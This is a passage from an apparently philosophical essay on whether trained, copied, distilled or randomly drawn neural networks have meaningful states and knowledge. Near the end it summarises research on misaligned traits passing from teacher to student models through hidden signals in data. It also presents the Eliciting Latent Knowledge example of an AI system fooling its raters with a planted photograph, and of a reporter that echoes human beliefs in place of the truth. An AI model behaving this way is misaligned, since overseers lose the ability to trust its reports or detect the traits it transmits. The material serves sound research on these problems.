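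The comparison with counting is not convincing. A count of "and" leaves out everything Kant said about his subjects, whereas a model can reproduce a name together with much of the information in the texts about its bearer. The designers' intentions also can't determine which Moreau a sentence is about, since the designers may never have heard of either. In the article's example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and an automatic message from the bank to "Samuel" can refer to just one of them although no employee has either in mind. But this works because one of them filled in a form and the bank's records lead back to him. In the case of Moreau, the closest equivalent to that connection runs through the training texts, so the article's account seems to need something like Koch's chain after all.

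A more radical objection is that neither sentence refers to anyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need a speaker's intentions to have a definite meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally take her to mean that, but most people would say that what she said was false. Her intention seems to have settled which kind of bat she was talking about.

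They accept that a speaker can sometimes rely on someone else's intention. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat is meant, the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They think such cases are rare among people, and they deny that deference can take the place of intentions in a language model. But a model repeats what others have said much more than people do. If the original speaker's intention can settle what "bat" means when Sita repeats it, it is not obvious why the Lyon club's report couldn't do the same for "Moreau" in a model that only repeats the report. The objection is stronger when a model combines many sources into a new sentence, with no single speaker whose intention could settle what it means.

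### Mixed sources and new conversations

Suppose a single model trains on 900 pages about the Lyon rider and 100 about the Quebec rider, and nothing in the pages distinguishes the two. The name traces back to both people. Koch discusses another version of the causal theory, from Gareth Evans, on which a name refers to the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that, for a language model, this information could be the stored statistics about the words around the name. The model's "Moreau" would then refer to the Lyon rider, and a sentence that came mainly from the Quebec pages would be a false claim about the Lyon rider.

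With 500 pages about each rider, there may be no fact about which one the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model can belong to many communities of speakers, and that what its words refer to may therefore be indeterminate. They add that the same happens to people on a smaller scale, as it would to a cycling fan who had read about both Moreaus and thought they were one person.

A user can also bring their own history to a conversation. Suppose someone from the Lyon club asks the model trained on the Quebec club's report whether Moreau won the spring race, and it answers, "Yes, Moreau won." Koch allows that a chatbot could take over the reference of a name from a user's message. In that case, the answer is about the Lyon rider, and it is false if officials have disqualified that rider. If the training text still determines the reference, the answer is true but useless to the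 user. It seems more natural to say that the user received a false answer, which requires knowing about the conversation but not about the training.

None of this settles what a model knows, and neither does Grindrod's account of meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences, produce meaningful text, but nobody would expect such a model to know much about cycling. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly warns that a link running back from a word to an object is a very thin connection.

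### Being trained on a text and knowing what it says

Whether a developer trained a model on a certain text is a question about the past, and it is easily confused with the separate question of whether the model knows what the text says. Suppose a letter and a newspaper article both report that a bridge closed in 1962. One developer trains a model on the letter, and another trains one on the article. Suppose also that the two runs end in the same weights, which is unlikely for large models, and that both models give the right date.

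Only one developer used the letter, whatever we discover about the present weights. But the model trained on the article can give the date just as well. If the journalist had checked the date and the letter's writer had guessed it, there may still be a difference between the models on a historical theory of knowledge, as there was between the two women with different sources for the location of Paris. But that difference would depend on how good each source was, and the letter is only one possible source of the date.

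Training on a text also doesn't guarantee that a model learns what it says. If the letter appears only once among millions of documents, the resulting updates might be too small for the model ever to give the date.

This affects what someone can expect from unlearning. If the letter's writer asks a developer to remove the letter, retraining without it satisfies the request, even if the new model still gives the date because it learned the date from the newspaper. If the writer wants the model to stop revealing the date, retraining may not be enough, and the developer has to test whether the new model can still give it. A developer might also make the model unable to give the date without removing all of the letter's other effects on its weights.

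Even a complete training log doesn't contain all the history that some theories of content require. The logs for the fees model and the spring model would list the same numbers, batches and weights. An auditor could repeat every step of both runs and find no error, but would still have to ask the people who collected the numbers whether they read them from a sign or a ruler.

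## Does a copied or distilled model inherit what the original knew?

Most models people use are copies. A company trains a model once and may run thousands of copies of its weight file on different machines. Copying duplicates the numbers in the file without any training, so a historical theory has to explain how the original's past could give content to the copy's states.

On Millikan's theory, a thing can inherit functions from whatever it copies, so a copied model can inherit functions from the original. A faulty copy can inherit them too, as a mispronounced word does in an example from Millikan's *Biofunctions* (2021). Suppose a model has a state that represents northern cities, and a disk fault changes one weight in a copy so that this state is high for Melbourne. On this view, the copy misrepresents Melbourne as a northern city, because the fault doesn't change what the state means.

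Dretske's theory fits copies less well, because it requires learning, and the copy itself has learned nothing. But if the learning had to happen in the same file, almost no model in use would have content, since models are normally copied from the computers that trained them. A follower of Dretske would do better to say that a copy meets this requirement if its weights result from the original's learning.

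### Averaging

Engineers sometimes average several models by setting each weight in a new model to the mean of the corresponding weights in the originals. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.4. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Modeling of Weights* that this can improve accuracy when the originals started from the same base model and were then trained further in different ways.

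Averaging the weights of models with separate origins can fail badly, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose that in one model unit 1 responds to cats and raises the output for "cat", while unit 2 does the same for dogs. Another model works equally well with the two units swapped. In the averaged model, both units respond equally to cats and dogs and raise both outputs equally, so the model can't tell the animals apart.

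A model made by averaging the weights of several others has more than one parent, as a child does. A child normally gets each gene whole from one parent, but an averaged weight may match none of the originals. For Millikan, inheritance depends on whether the useful property carries over. If all the originals have a state for northern cities in the same units, the average will probably have one too because they did, and that state can inherit the function of theirs. A useful state that none of the originals had would inherit no function, although it might acquire one later if engineers kept the model because of it.

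### Distillation

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs, not from its weights. Suppose both models read "In Oslo, December is", and the next word can only be "cold", "dark" or "warm". The training program compares the teacher's probability for each word, *q*, with the student's, *p*:

*loss = the sum, over all the words, of q × ln(q/p)*

| Next word | Teacher (*q*) | Student (*p*) | *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) |
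|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| dark | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| warm | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 |

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Each update follows the rule for ordinary training, except that the teacher's probability replaces the actual outcome:

*change in the weight from a state = η × (q − p) × h*

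Suppose the text continues with "dark". Ordinary training would raise the student's probability for "dark", but distillation lowers it from 0.3 towards the teacher's 0.2. Facts about Oslo can affect the student only through the teacher and the choice of texts.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) flattened the teacher's probabilities by raising a setting called temperature, which makes the less likely words count for more. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. They also found it helpful to reward the student a little for predicting the correct answers. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, so it is better for its errors to lean towards the correct answers.

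The student's weights are not copies of the teacher's, and its internal states may not correspond to the teacher's, so its functions must come from something other than copying. A comparable case is Millikan's baby sea otter, which has a learning mechanism whose function is to make it eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the baby acquires a state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins, and if she eats abalones, it acquires one for abalones.

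Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* sets out when a product gets a function in this way. The mechanism that makes the product must have that function and perform it by first making the product, and it must have made the product in roughly the normal way. The otter's mechanism feeds the baby by giving it the mother's habits, so the baby's habit has the function of feeding it. People likewise run distillation programs to get a cheaper model that gives good answers, and the programs do this by making the student match the teacher. On Millikan's theory, the student's states can therefore have the function of helping it give good answers.

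The student also has its own history of learning, which matters more for Dretske and Papineau. But its training rewarded it for matching the teacher, so the question about human raters comes up again. If the teacher learned about Oslo from accurate books, Oslo's climate helps to explain the teacher's probabilities, and through them the student's. The chain from Oslo to the student is one link longer, and the student can also inherit the teacher's mistakes.

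### Weights from another network

A network can also produce the weights of another network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes one type, called a hypernetwork, which takes a description of a task and outputs weights for a target network. During training, the target network performs the task with those weights, and the training program adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the target network's error. After training, the hypernetwork can produce weights in a single pass. *Text2Weight* (2025) describes another kind of generator that works from written descriptions and can produce good weights for tasks it was not trained on.

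Suppose such a generator makes a network that sorts mushrooms, although none of the networks it was trained on did. The new network has learned nothing either, so under Dretske's condition its states have no content. Millikan can treat those states like a chameleon's new skin pattern, because the generator has the function of making weights that suit the description it receives. Shea can give the network a task by appealing to the purpose of whoever requested the network.

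The generators may be doing something much closer to copying. Zeng and colleagues examined four methods that learn from collections of trained weights, much as image generators learn from pictures. One of them, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each store a three-dimensional shape. Any two networks in its training collection were more than 50 apart, measured by the overall distance between their weights. But 94.4 per cent of the networks it generated were within 10 of a training network, and the shapes were almost identical.

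Adding random noise to trained weights balanced novelty and performance as well as three of the four methods did. The fourth, p-diff, was trained on 300 versions of a single model, saved at successive training steps, and the networks it generated closely resembled averages of those versions. Most of these generated networks therefore have a history similar to that of an averaged model or a slightly damaged copy, and can inherit functions in the same way.

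Good performance doesn't show that a generator does more than nearly copy trained models, because a near-copy could also perform well. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of generating weights, reports that a generator called RPG produced a large image-recognition model whose accuracy was within a few tenths of a percentage point of that of an ordinarily trained model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

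Distillation can pass on traits that the training data never mentions. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to have a trait such as a love of owls, and had it produce data consisting only of numbers. They then trained a student model on these numbers and asked it about its preferences.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the data was computer code. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Its student also produced harmful outputs, even though the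 researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) helps to explain why with a version that uses images. A network has one set of outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a spare set that does nothing useful. The teacher trains on digits, which changes the spare outputs only because both sets depend on the same earlier layers. The student starts from the same weights and trains on images of pure noise to match the teacher's spare outputs. The student gets better at recognising digits, even though it never sees one during this training.

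Suppose a shared weight *s* produces a digit score of 1 × *s* and a spare score of 2 × *s*, and both models start with *s* = 1. Training on digits moves the teacher's *s* to 1.5, so its spare score rises from 2 to 3. The student is trained only to match that spare score, but doing so also moves its *s* to 1.5 and gives it the teacher's digit score. If the student's spare score had been −2 × *s*, reaching 3 would have required moving *s* to −1.5, and its digit score would have fallen to −1.5 instead of rising to 1.5.

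*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that the two models must share their starting weights, because the link between a love of owls and certain numbers is an arbitrary feature of a particular network. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found this conclusion too strong. They trained Pythia models, small language models with 160 million weights, on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points.

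A shared starting point therefore helped a great deal but was not necessary. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of lists of numbers, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) suggests in its title that the effect comes from LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also tested training without LoRA and still found the effect.

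To test what carried the preference, they also replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, weighted by how often the teacher had used each as the first number in a list. In the Pythia models, this kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, so much of the signal there was just a tendency to choose some numbers more often than others. In the OLMo models, it kept only 5 to 36 per cent.

The student began as a copy of a model that already had whatever states GPT-4.1 uses for owls, and the further training made those states more influential. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 learned what an owl is from numbers. On a historical theory, the states can keep the functions they inherited by copying. But training kept the change because it helped the student match lists of numbers, so the new habit of praising owls is a by-product, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

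The digit experiment is a harder case for historical theories because the student gained an ability. The student's new states reduced error only on noise, so its own training did not give them the function of recognising digits. They can still guide it to the right answer, so a role theory could count them as being about digits. Dretske would have to say they are not about digits, at least until the student's success with digits affects what it learns.

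In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the teachers' history affected how much of a preference they passed on, but only through their present weights. The teachers were trained to prefer bears on documents with the sentences about bears either at the start or at the end. Both groups preferred bears about equally, but those given the sentences at the start passed on much less of the preference. Since the student receives nothing but the teacher's outputs, a duplicate of either teacher with no past would pass on just as much.

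### The student of an accidental teacher

Suppose a random number generator produces a network that takes a city's name and gives probabilities for its December weather. By luck, it is right about 950 cities and wrong about 50, including Nairobi, which it classifies as cold. An engineer distils it into a student model that gives the same answers. Inside the student, a state M is high for most cities with cold Decembers and raises the probability of "cold".

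On a history-free theory, if M has content, so does any state in the teacher that meets the same conditions. On a historical theory, the teacher's outputs meant nothing. The student has a training history, but it consists of matching those outputs.

On Dretske's theory, M's meaning depends on what it reliably indicated during training, which was the teacher's preference for "cold". M would then mean something like "the teacher favours 'cold'". Strangely, if the student had departed from the teacher and called Nairobi warm, it would have made a mistake, even though it would have told the user the truth. Papineau's theory has a similar result if we consider only what training rewarded. Shea's does too, because he requires information to have a non-accidental source, and the teacher's answers fit the weather by accident.

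Millikan's theory allows the student's states to have content even though the teacher's have none. Roloff notes that if a device has no function, its products can't derive functions from it. But the student is a product of the distillation program, not of the teacher, and the program has a function because people use it for a purpose. The teacher's role is like that of the leaf under a chameleon. The chameleon's matching colour has a function whether or not the leaf does.

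If the engineer wanted a model that gives good answers about the weather, M can therefore have the derived function of helping the model give them. M could then mean that a city has cold Decembers, and the student would misrepresent Nairobi, although the teacher did not when it gave the same output. The student would thus get meaning from a teacher that may have had none, which seems natural in a similar case involving people. If Swampman told a child that Paris is in France, the child would understand the sentence and could believe it, whether or not Swampman could do either.

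It also matters why the engineer chose this teacher. If the engineer tested many random networks against weather records and distilled the best, real Decembers help to explain why the student exists and has M. Lalor makes a similar point about the children of swampmen. The first generation survives to have children because its inner states fit the world, so even a theory that relies on evolution could give content to the second generation's inner states. One objection is that evolution normally selects traits one at a time, whereas here it would select a whole creature at once. Lalor replies that this is unusual but still selection. The objection is stronger for M, because the engineer chose a whole network and M might have contributed little to its success. If the engineer distilled the first random network available, the weather played no part.

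Even if the student has beliefs, they may not be knowledge. On Goldman's theory, the student would not know that Oslo has cold Decembers, because what it learned came from a random process. If the accidental teacher had sorted photographs instead, its student would have a stronger claim to knowledge, because it could respond reliably to new pictures, as Swampman can with his eyes.

### Correction by the world

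Now suppose the engineer checks the student's answers against thermometers and trains it further on the readings. Larger errors cause larger changes, so this training corrects the 50 wrong answers and barely changes the other 950. It is therefore unclear whether the training gives the states behind the right answers any new content.

Lalor's account implies that it does. He argues that feedback can reinforce a response that was right the first time, and that this reinforcement is enough to causally explain why the response continues. M has passed a test that it could have failed, because the thermometer readings would have weakened it if it had led to wrong answers about Oslo and Toronto. This answers the possible objection that M would have survived just as well if nobody had checked.

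The case is stronger if training includes weight decay. Decay of 0.1 per cent a step would, on its own, shrink the weight from M to about 37 per cent of its original size after 1,000 steps. If the thermometer readings keep the weight large, M is still influential because it fits the weather. Dretske, Papineau and Shea could then say that M has come to be about cold Decembers, although none of their theories specifies exactly when this happens.

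The correction may not affect everything the student took from the teacher. M helps with many cities, so tests on Oslo and Toronto can give M a function that also matters for an untested city. But if the student has a separate state that works only for Reykjavik, and the readings never include Reykjavik, that state remains only because it matched the teacher.

Correction can also begin during distillation, if the engineer mixes in correct answers as Hinton and colleagues did. Suppose the teacher gives "cold" a probability of 0.9 for Nairobi, and the real readings, which are "warm", get a tenth of the weight in the loss. The student's target for "cold" falls to 0.81, so the weather has some influence but the student still learns the mistake. For Oslo, the readings and the teacher's output both push the student towards "cold", so both help explain why training strengthens M.

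None of this changes the teacher's file. If the historical theories are right, a copy of the corrected student could inherit a state that is about Oslo's weather, even though the teacher's own "cold" for Oslo would still mean nothing.

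## What if the weights came about by chance?

A program that sets weights at random could produce a good network in two ways. It could draw a single, untested set of weights that happens to work, which would be a pure accident, like Swampman. Or it could draw many sets, test each on some data and keep one that passes. A pure accident is practically impossible for any large network, but researchers have made thousands of small networks by testing random draws.

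### How unlikely is a pure accident?

A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. Written out, that number would have about 4.8 billion digits and fill 1.6 million pages at 3,000 digits a page.

The chance of drawing a good model is higher than this suggests, because many settings behave almost identically. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, allowed for this in studying Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the chance of randomly drawing any weights in a region around the trained ones that gave nearly the same next-token probabilities, and got about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The observable universe contains about 10 to the power of 80 atoms, so this is about as likely as correctly guessing, 4.5 million times in a row,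 which atom someone has in mind.

Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their estimate is. Their method tends to underestimate the chance, and it leaves out other regions where the weights might work equally well. But even if the true number had only a hundredth as many zeros as their estimate, it would still have 3.6 million.

### Guess and Check

If the test is easy, testing many random networks and keeping one that passes makes success much more likely. Suppose each random network labels 20 pictures "yes" or "no" as if by tossing a coin. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A program that tests 1,000 networks a second would take about 17 minutes on average to find one that passes. Each extra picture doubles the time, so 40 pictures would take about 35 years.

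Researchers call this procedure Guess and Check. Networks found this way get considerably more than half of new pictures right, whereas coin tosses would get only half. One proposed explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that do badly. If so, a random draw that fits the training data is likely to do well on new data too.

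One reason to expect this is that a simple rule needs only a few of a network's units, which leaves the other units' weights free to vary. Suppose each weight can take ten values and a unit has three incoming weights. If the unit's outgoing weight is zero, all 1,000 settings of the incoming weights give the same outputs. A complicated rule that depends on every unit allows far less variation.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, used this idea in a proof about large networks drawn evenly from all those that fit the data. They assumed that a much smaller network could also explain the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they showed that the large network is very likely to satisfy:

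*share of new cases it gets wrong ≤ wdWD/n*

Here *w* and *d* are the small network's width (the number of units in a layer) and depth (the number of layers), *W* and *D* are the large network's, and *n* is the number of training examples. For a small network of width 5 and depth 2 and a large one of width 100 and depth 10, *wdWD* is 10,000, so the result is informative only if there are well over 10,000 examples. Madhow and Wang accept that the procedure they analyse is infeasible. Their proof supports the volume hypothesis, but not for the very small datasets on which researchers have tried Guess and Check.

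### Does gradient descent do better?

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, after testing Guess and Check on pairs of image classes, such as two handwritten digits. Their networks did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by gradient descent. The networks had over 10,000 weights but only 2 to 32 training pictures, so a network could have fitted every training picture and still got all 10,000 test pictures wrong.

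This result depended on comparing networks with similar losses. Even if two networks label every training picture correctly, one can have a lower loss because it separates the classes more clearly. In the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, the researchers said that if losses weren't matched, gradient descent would do much better than Guess and Check, because Guess and Check mostly finds networks with higher losses.

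*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argued that gradient descent had also been at an unfair disadvantage. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 training pictures of 0s and 7s. With the original starting weights, average accuracy on new pictures was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. But those starting weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network got every training picture right, and training almost stopped. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and Check did not improve, because in these networks multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number never changes which answer gets the higher score.

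Peleg and Hein also applied gradient descent to networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training pictures perfectly, but further training improved almost all of them on new pictures. This is strong evidence that, with so little data, the best networks are only a small fraction of those that fit.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about matrix factorisation, in which a model fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying matrices together. Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until a draw that fits the known entries predicts the missing ones no better than an untested draw. It improves as the model multiplies more matrices.

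A two-by-two table shows why width can do harm. In the narrowest model, each entry is the product of a random number for its row and another for its column, so the rows are multiples of each other. If the top row is 1 and 2 and the bottom row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6. In a very wide model, each entry is the sum of many such products, and the four entries vary almost independently, so matching three of them gives almost no information about the fourth. Multiplying many random matrices of a fixed width instead brings the rows closer to being multiples of each other, which helps if the true table has that pattern.

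These effects don't hold consistently for images, so the effect of a network's shape seems to depend on the task. Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference to Guess and Check and depth made it worse. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that wider networks did better and depth had mixed effects.

Pakman and colleagues also suggested that much of the disagreement about gradient descent comes from the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training pictures, whereas Yang and colleagues used far more and found that typical random fits often did as well as gradient descent or better. Guess and Check would take too long on datasets of intermediate size, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. This let them estimate the most likely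 test accuracy of a random fit. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The table gives the accuracy of their smallest network on new pictures of handwritten digits, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Training pictures | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
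| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

They tried three networks on two sets of pictures, and in all six cases the gap was smaller with 600 training pictures than with 30. But in three of the six it grew slightly between 300 and 600, and gradient descent always did better. Although the experiments don't show that gradient descent is unnecessary, they do show that a network can come from random draws and still handle many pictures that played no part in choosing it. Such a network is therefore a serious candidate for having states with content.

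### Choosing among random weights

Some networks consist entirely of random weights but owe their abilities to gradient descent. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues gave each connection in a random network a probability of being switched on, and trained only those probabilities. The resulting network correctly classified 65.4 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave each connection a score instead, trained the scores and kept the connections that scored highest. The connections they kept from a large random network formed a smaller one that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a much harder collection.

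In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) kept every connection and selected its weight from a fixed set of random values. With eight values per connection, their networks reached 98.2 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 91 per cent on CIFAR-10. Networks with only one random value per connection got about 10 per cent on both, no better than guessing.

Each number in these networks is random, but error on the training data guided the choice of which numbers to use. Choosing one of eight options takes three bits of information, so choosing for a million connections takes three million bits. A historical theorist can therefore treat these networks much like ordinary trained ones.

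In the more recent *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) consider it hopeless to guess a billion weights from scratch, so they started with a trained language model. They made thousands of copies, changed each copy's weights slightly at random, tested the copies on a set of problems and kept the best. When the best 50 voted on each answer, they mostly matched or beat models that had received standard further training, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers. This method is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because the changes are random and the test only determines which ones survive.

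### The checked and unchecked twins

Testing a network doesn't change its weights, so two identical networks could differ only in whether they had passed a test. For example, a tiny network that sorts very small pictures into 0s and 7s might have 24 weights, each either +1 or −1. That gives about 17 million possible settings, so two people could draw the same one by chance. Ana draws networks at random, tests each on 20 labelled pictures, and keeps the first that gets all 20 right. Ben draws once, happens to get the same weights, and never tests them.

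Both networks later label a smudged 7 as a 0. On a theory that ignores history, either both have misrepresented the picture or neither has. A historical theory could imply that only Ana's network made a mistake, because only hers was kept for sorting digits correctly.

Even if Ana tested her network, its success would not explain why she has it if she would have kept it whatever its score. On a historical theory, what the network's states mean may therefore depend on what Ana would have done if it had failed the test.

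The theories disagree about how much her test achieves. On Dretske's theory, a state has content only if a learning process gave it control over some movement. The states in Ana's network controlled the output as soon as she drew the weights, so her test didn't give them that control. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing a high C, the auditions explain why all its members can sing that note, but not why any particular member can. So on Dretske's theory, neither network's states have content. Garson's notion of selection may not apply either, because Ana's networks pass or fail independently, whereas Gan and Isola's copies competed for 50 places.

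On Millikan's theory, Ana's network doesn't get a function by copying, since it isn't a copy of an earlier network that sorted digits. If she copies the file because the network passed, the copy can get a function that way. Similarly, the response to predators in Peters's animal had no selection history, but the same response in its offspring did. Ana's original network can still have a derived function, because her search program is for producing digit sorters and produced this one in the normal way. On Shea's theory, it could also have a task, either because Ana wanted a digit sorter or because she kept it in response to feedback. Ben's network has no such task until someone puts it to use.

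A defender of these theories could compare the twins to two patches of identical skin, only one of which is sunburned. But the sun changed the skin it burned, whereas Ana's test did nothing to her network. The test is more like a safety inspector's approval of one of two identical ladders, which gives a buyer a reason to choose that ladder but doesn't make it stronger. Ana likewise has a reason to trust her network that Ben lacks, which matters for what each knows about their networks.

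The test also does little to determine which content the network's states have. Suppose every 0 among the 20 pictures contains a closed loop and none of the 7s does. A network that sorted pictures by whether they had a loop would also pass. The smudge on the later 7 may close a loop. The network's answer would then be wrong if it means "this is a 0" but right if it means "this has a loop". The test result is consistent with both meanings, though Ana's purpose could determine which one the answer has.

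We also can't easily tell which of the network's internal states the test selected. Ana kept the whole network, and some of its states may have contributed nothing to sorting the pictures. She could switch off one state and run the 20 pictures again. If the network failed, that state helps to explain why she kept the network, because she would have discarded it without that state. But Ben would get the same result from the same experiment, so the twins' states do not differ in what they contribute to the sorting.

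I think the best position for a historical theorist is that one test of this kind does very little.

Ana's selection among random draws can give her network as a whole the function of sorting digits, but it gives little reason to say that the states inside her network mean something that the states inside Ben's do not. The theorist then needs to explain why evolution does more, since it also keeps some random variations and discards others. A good answer is that evolution works in many rounds, each starting from the survivors of the last, so earlier selection affects which new variations can arise, while Ana's search starts afresh with every draw. But this is a difference of degree, and none of the theories specifies how many rounds are enough.

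### Performance as evidence of a past

In practice, an auditor can usually rule out that a capable network is an unchecked accident like Ben's. Suppose the auditor asks an unfamiliar network a yes-or-no question about each of 100 new pictures, and it gets them all right. If unchecked random networks answer as if by tossing coins, the chance that one would get all 100 right is about 1 in 1.3 million trillion trillion.

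Even an auditor who strongly suspected that the weights came about by chance should change their mind after this result. Suppose the auditor had thought the network was a million times more likely to be an unchecked draw than to have been trained, and that only one trained network in ten would get all 100 pictures right. Once the network got them all right, the odds would be more than 100 billion trillion to one that it had been trained.

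The coin-toss assumption makes these odds too extreme, because random networks are more likely to follow simple rules. If one class of pictures is much darker than the other, an unchecked network might separate them quite often. The auditor should therefore choose a task that no very simple rule can solve. For a language model, the estimate for Pythia 31M suggests that chance can be ruled out even after allowing for large errors.

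The pictures also have to be new. Ana's network was bound to get her 20 pictures right, because she would have discarded it otherwise. If someone draws a billion networks at random and shows the auditor only the best, that network has been selected, even if the auditor never hears about the others.

Good performance on new data is excellent evidence that a large network has some history of selection, or is a copy of one that does, but much weaker evidence about the kind of selection. Gradient descent, distillation and, for small networks, Guess and Check can all produce such networks. A historical theorist without training records could be almost certain that a capable language model was not a Swampman and still not know what its training had rewarded.

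## Does eliciting latent knowledge need a history-free notion of knowing?

An auditor who can't tell what a model's training rewarded may still need to find out what the model knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, made this a research problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report information it uses to make predictions but does not state in its outputs.

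### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. The vault's machinery can stop very sophisticated robbers, but it is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. People rate some of these videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

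The search can find a plan that looks good but isn't. One plan might lock the robber out, while another might let the robber take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the two predicted videos look the same, people will rate the plans equally. Extra cameras make the trick harder, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them too.

Christiano and colleagues think that the predictor "knows" about the photograph in the second case. They infer this because it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond at the end of a many-step plan, which it could hardly do without keeping track of the photograph. This inference is good only if the prediction was hard. A predictor that always predicted a diamond at the end, because most videos end with one, would also be right.

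They propose adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers can't train the reporter on cases like the photograph, because they don't know the right answers. They can only train it on scenes that people can judge, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

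To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, with rules that give the probability of each variable's values based on the values of the variables pointing to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in the room. The people who label the training scenes have a simpler net, with a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad.

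The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the people's variables. It searches the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the matching description. They fear getting a human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. When a photograph is in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator that it is still there.

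Training may not favour the direct translator. If people judge 10,000 simple scenes correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator can both score 10,000. If people misjudge ten of them, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the direct translator scores 9,990.

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might count against the human simulator. A penalty for complexity, for example, might rule it out because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor reasons about atoms, a reporter that translates atoms into diamonds and robbers could be even more complex. None of the penalties clearly worked in every case. They depend on properties such as the reporter's complexity, running time and consistency, not on how the predictor got its weights.

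### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues test their ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which that training would fail. The predictor has to be possible, but it counts "regardless of how likely that is". The breaker has to describe how the predictor works, but not how it came to work that way.

Their formal problem statement requires that the reporter never give an answer that the model clearly "knows" is worse than another. They don't define "knows", but they list features that together would be strong evidence that a model knew better. The most important are:

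1. The question is plainly about something in the world, and the two answers are very different.
2. The model understands how people use the words in the question.
3. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and this correlation reduces the model's error, including on the input at hand.

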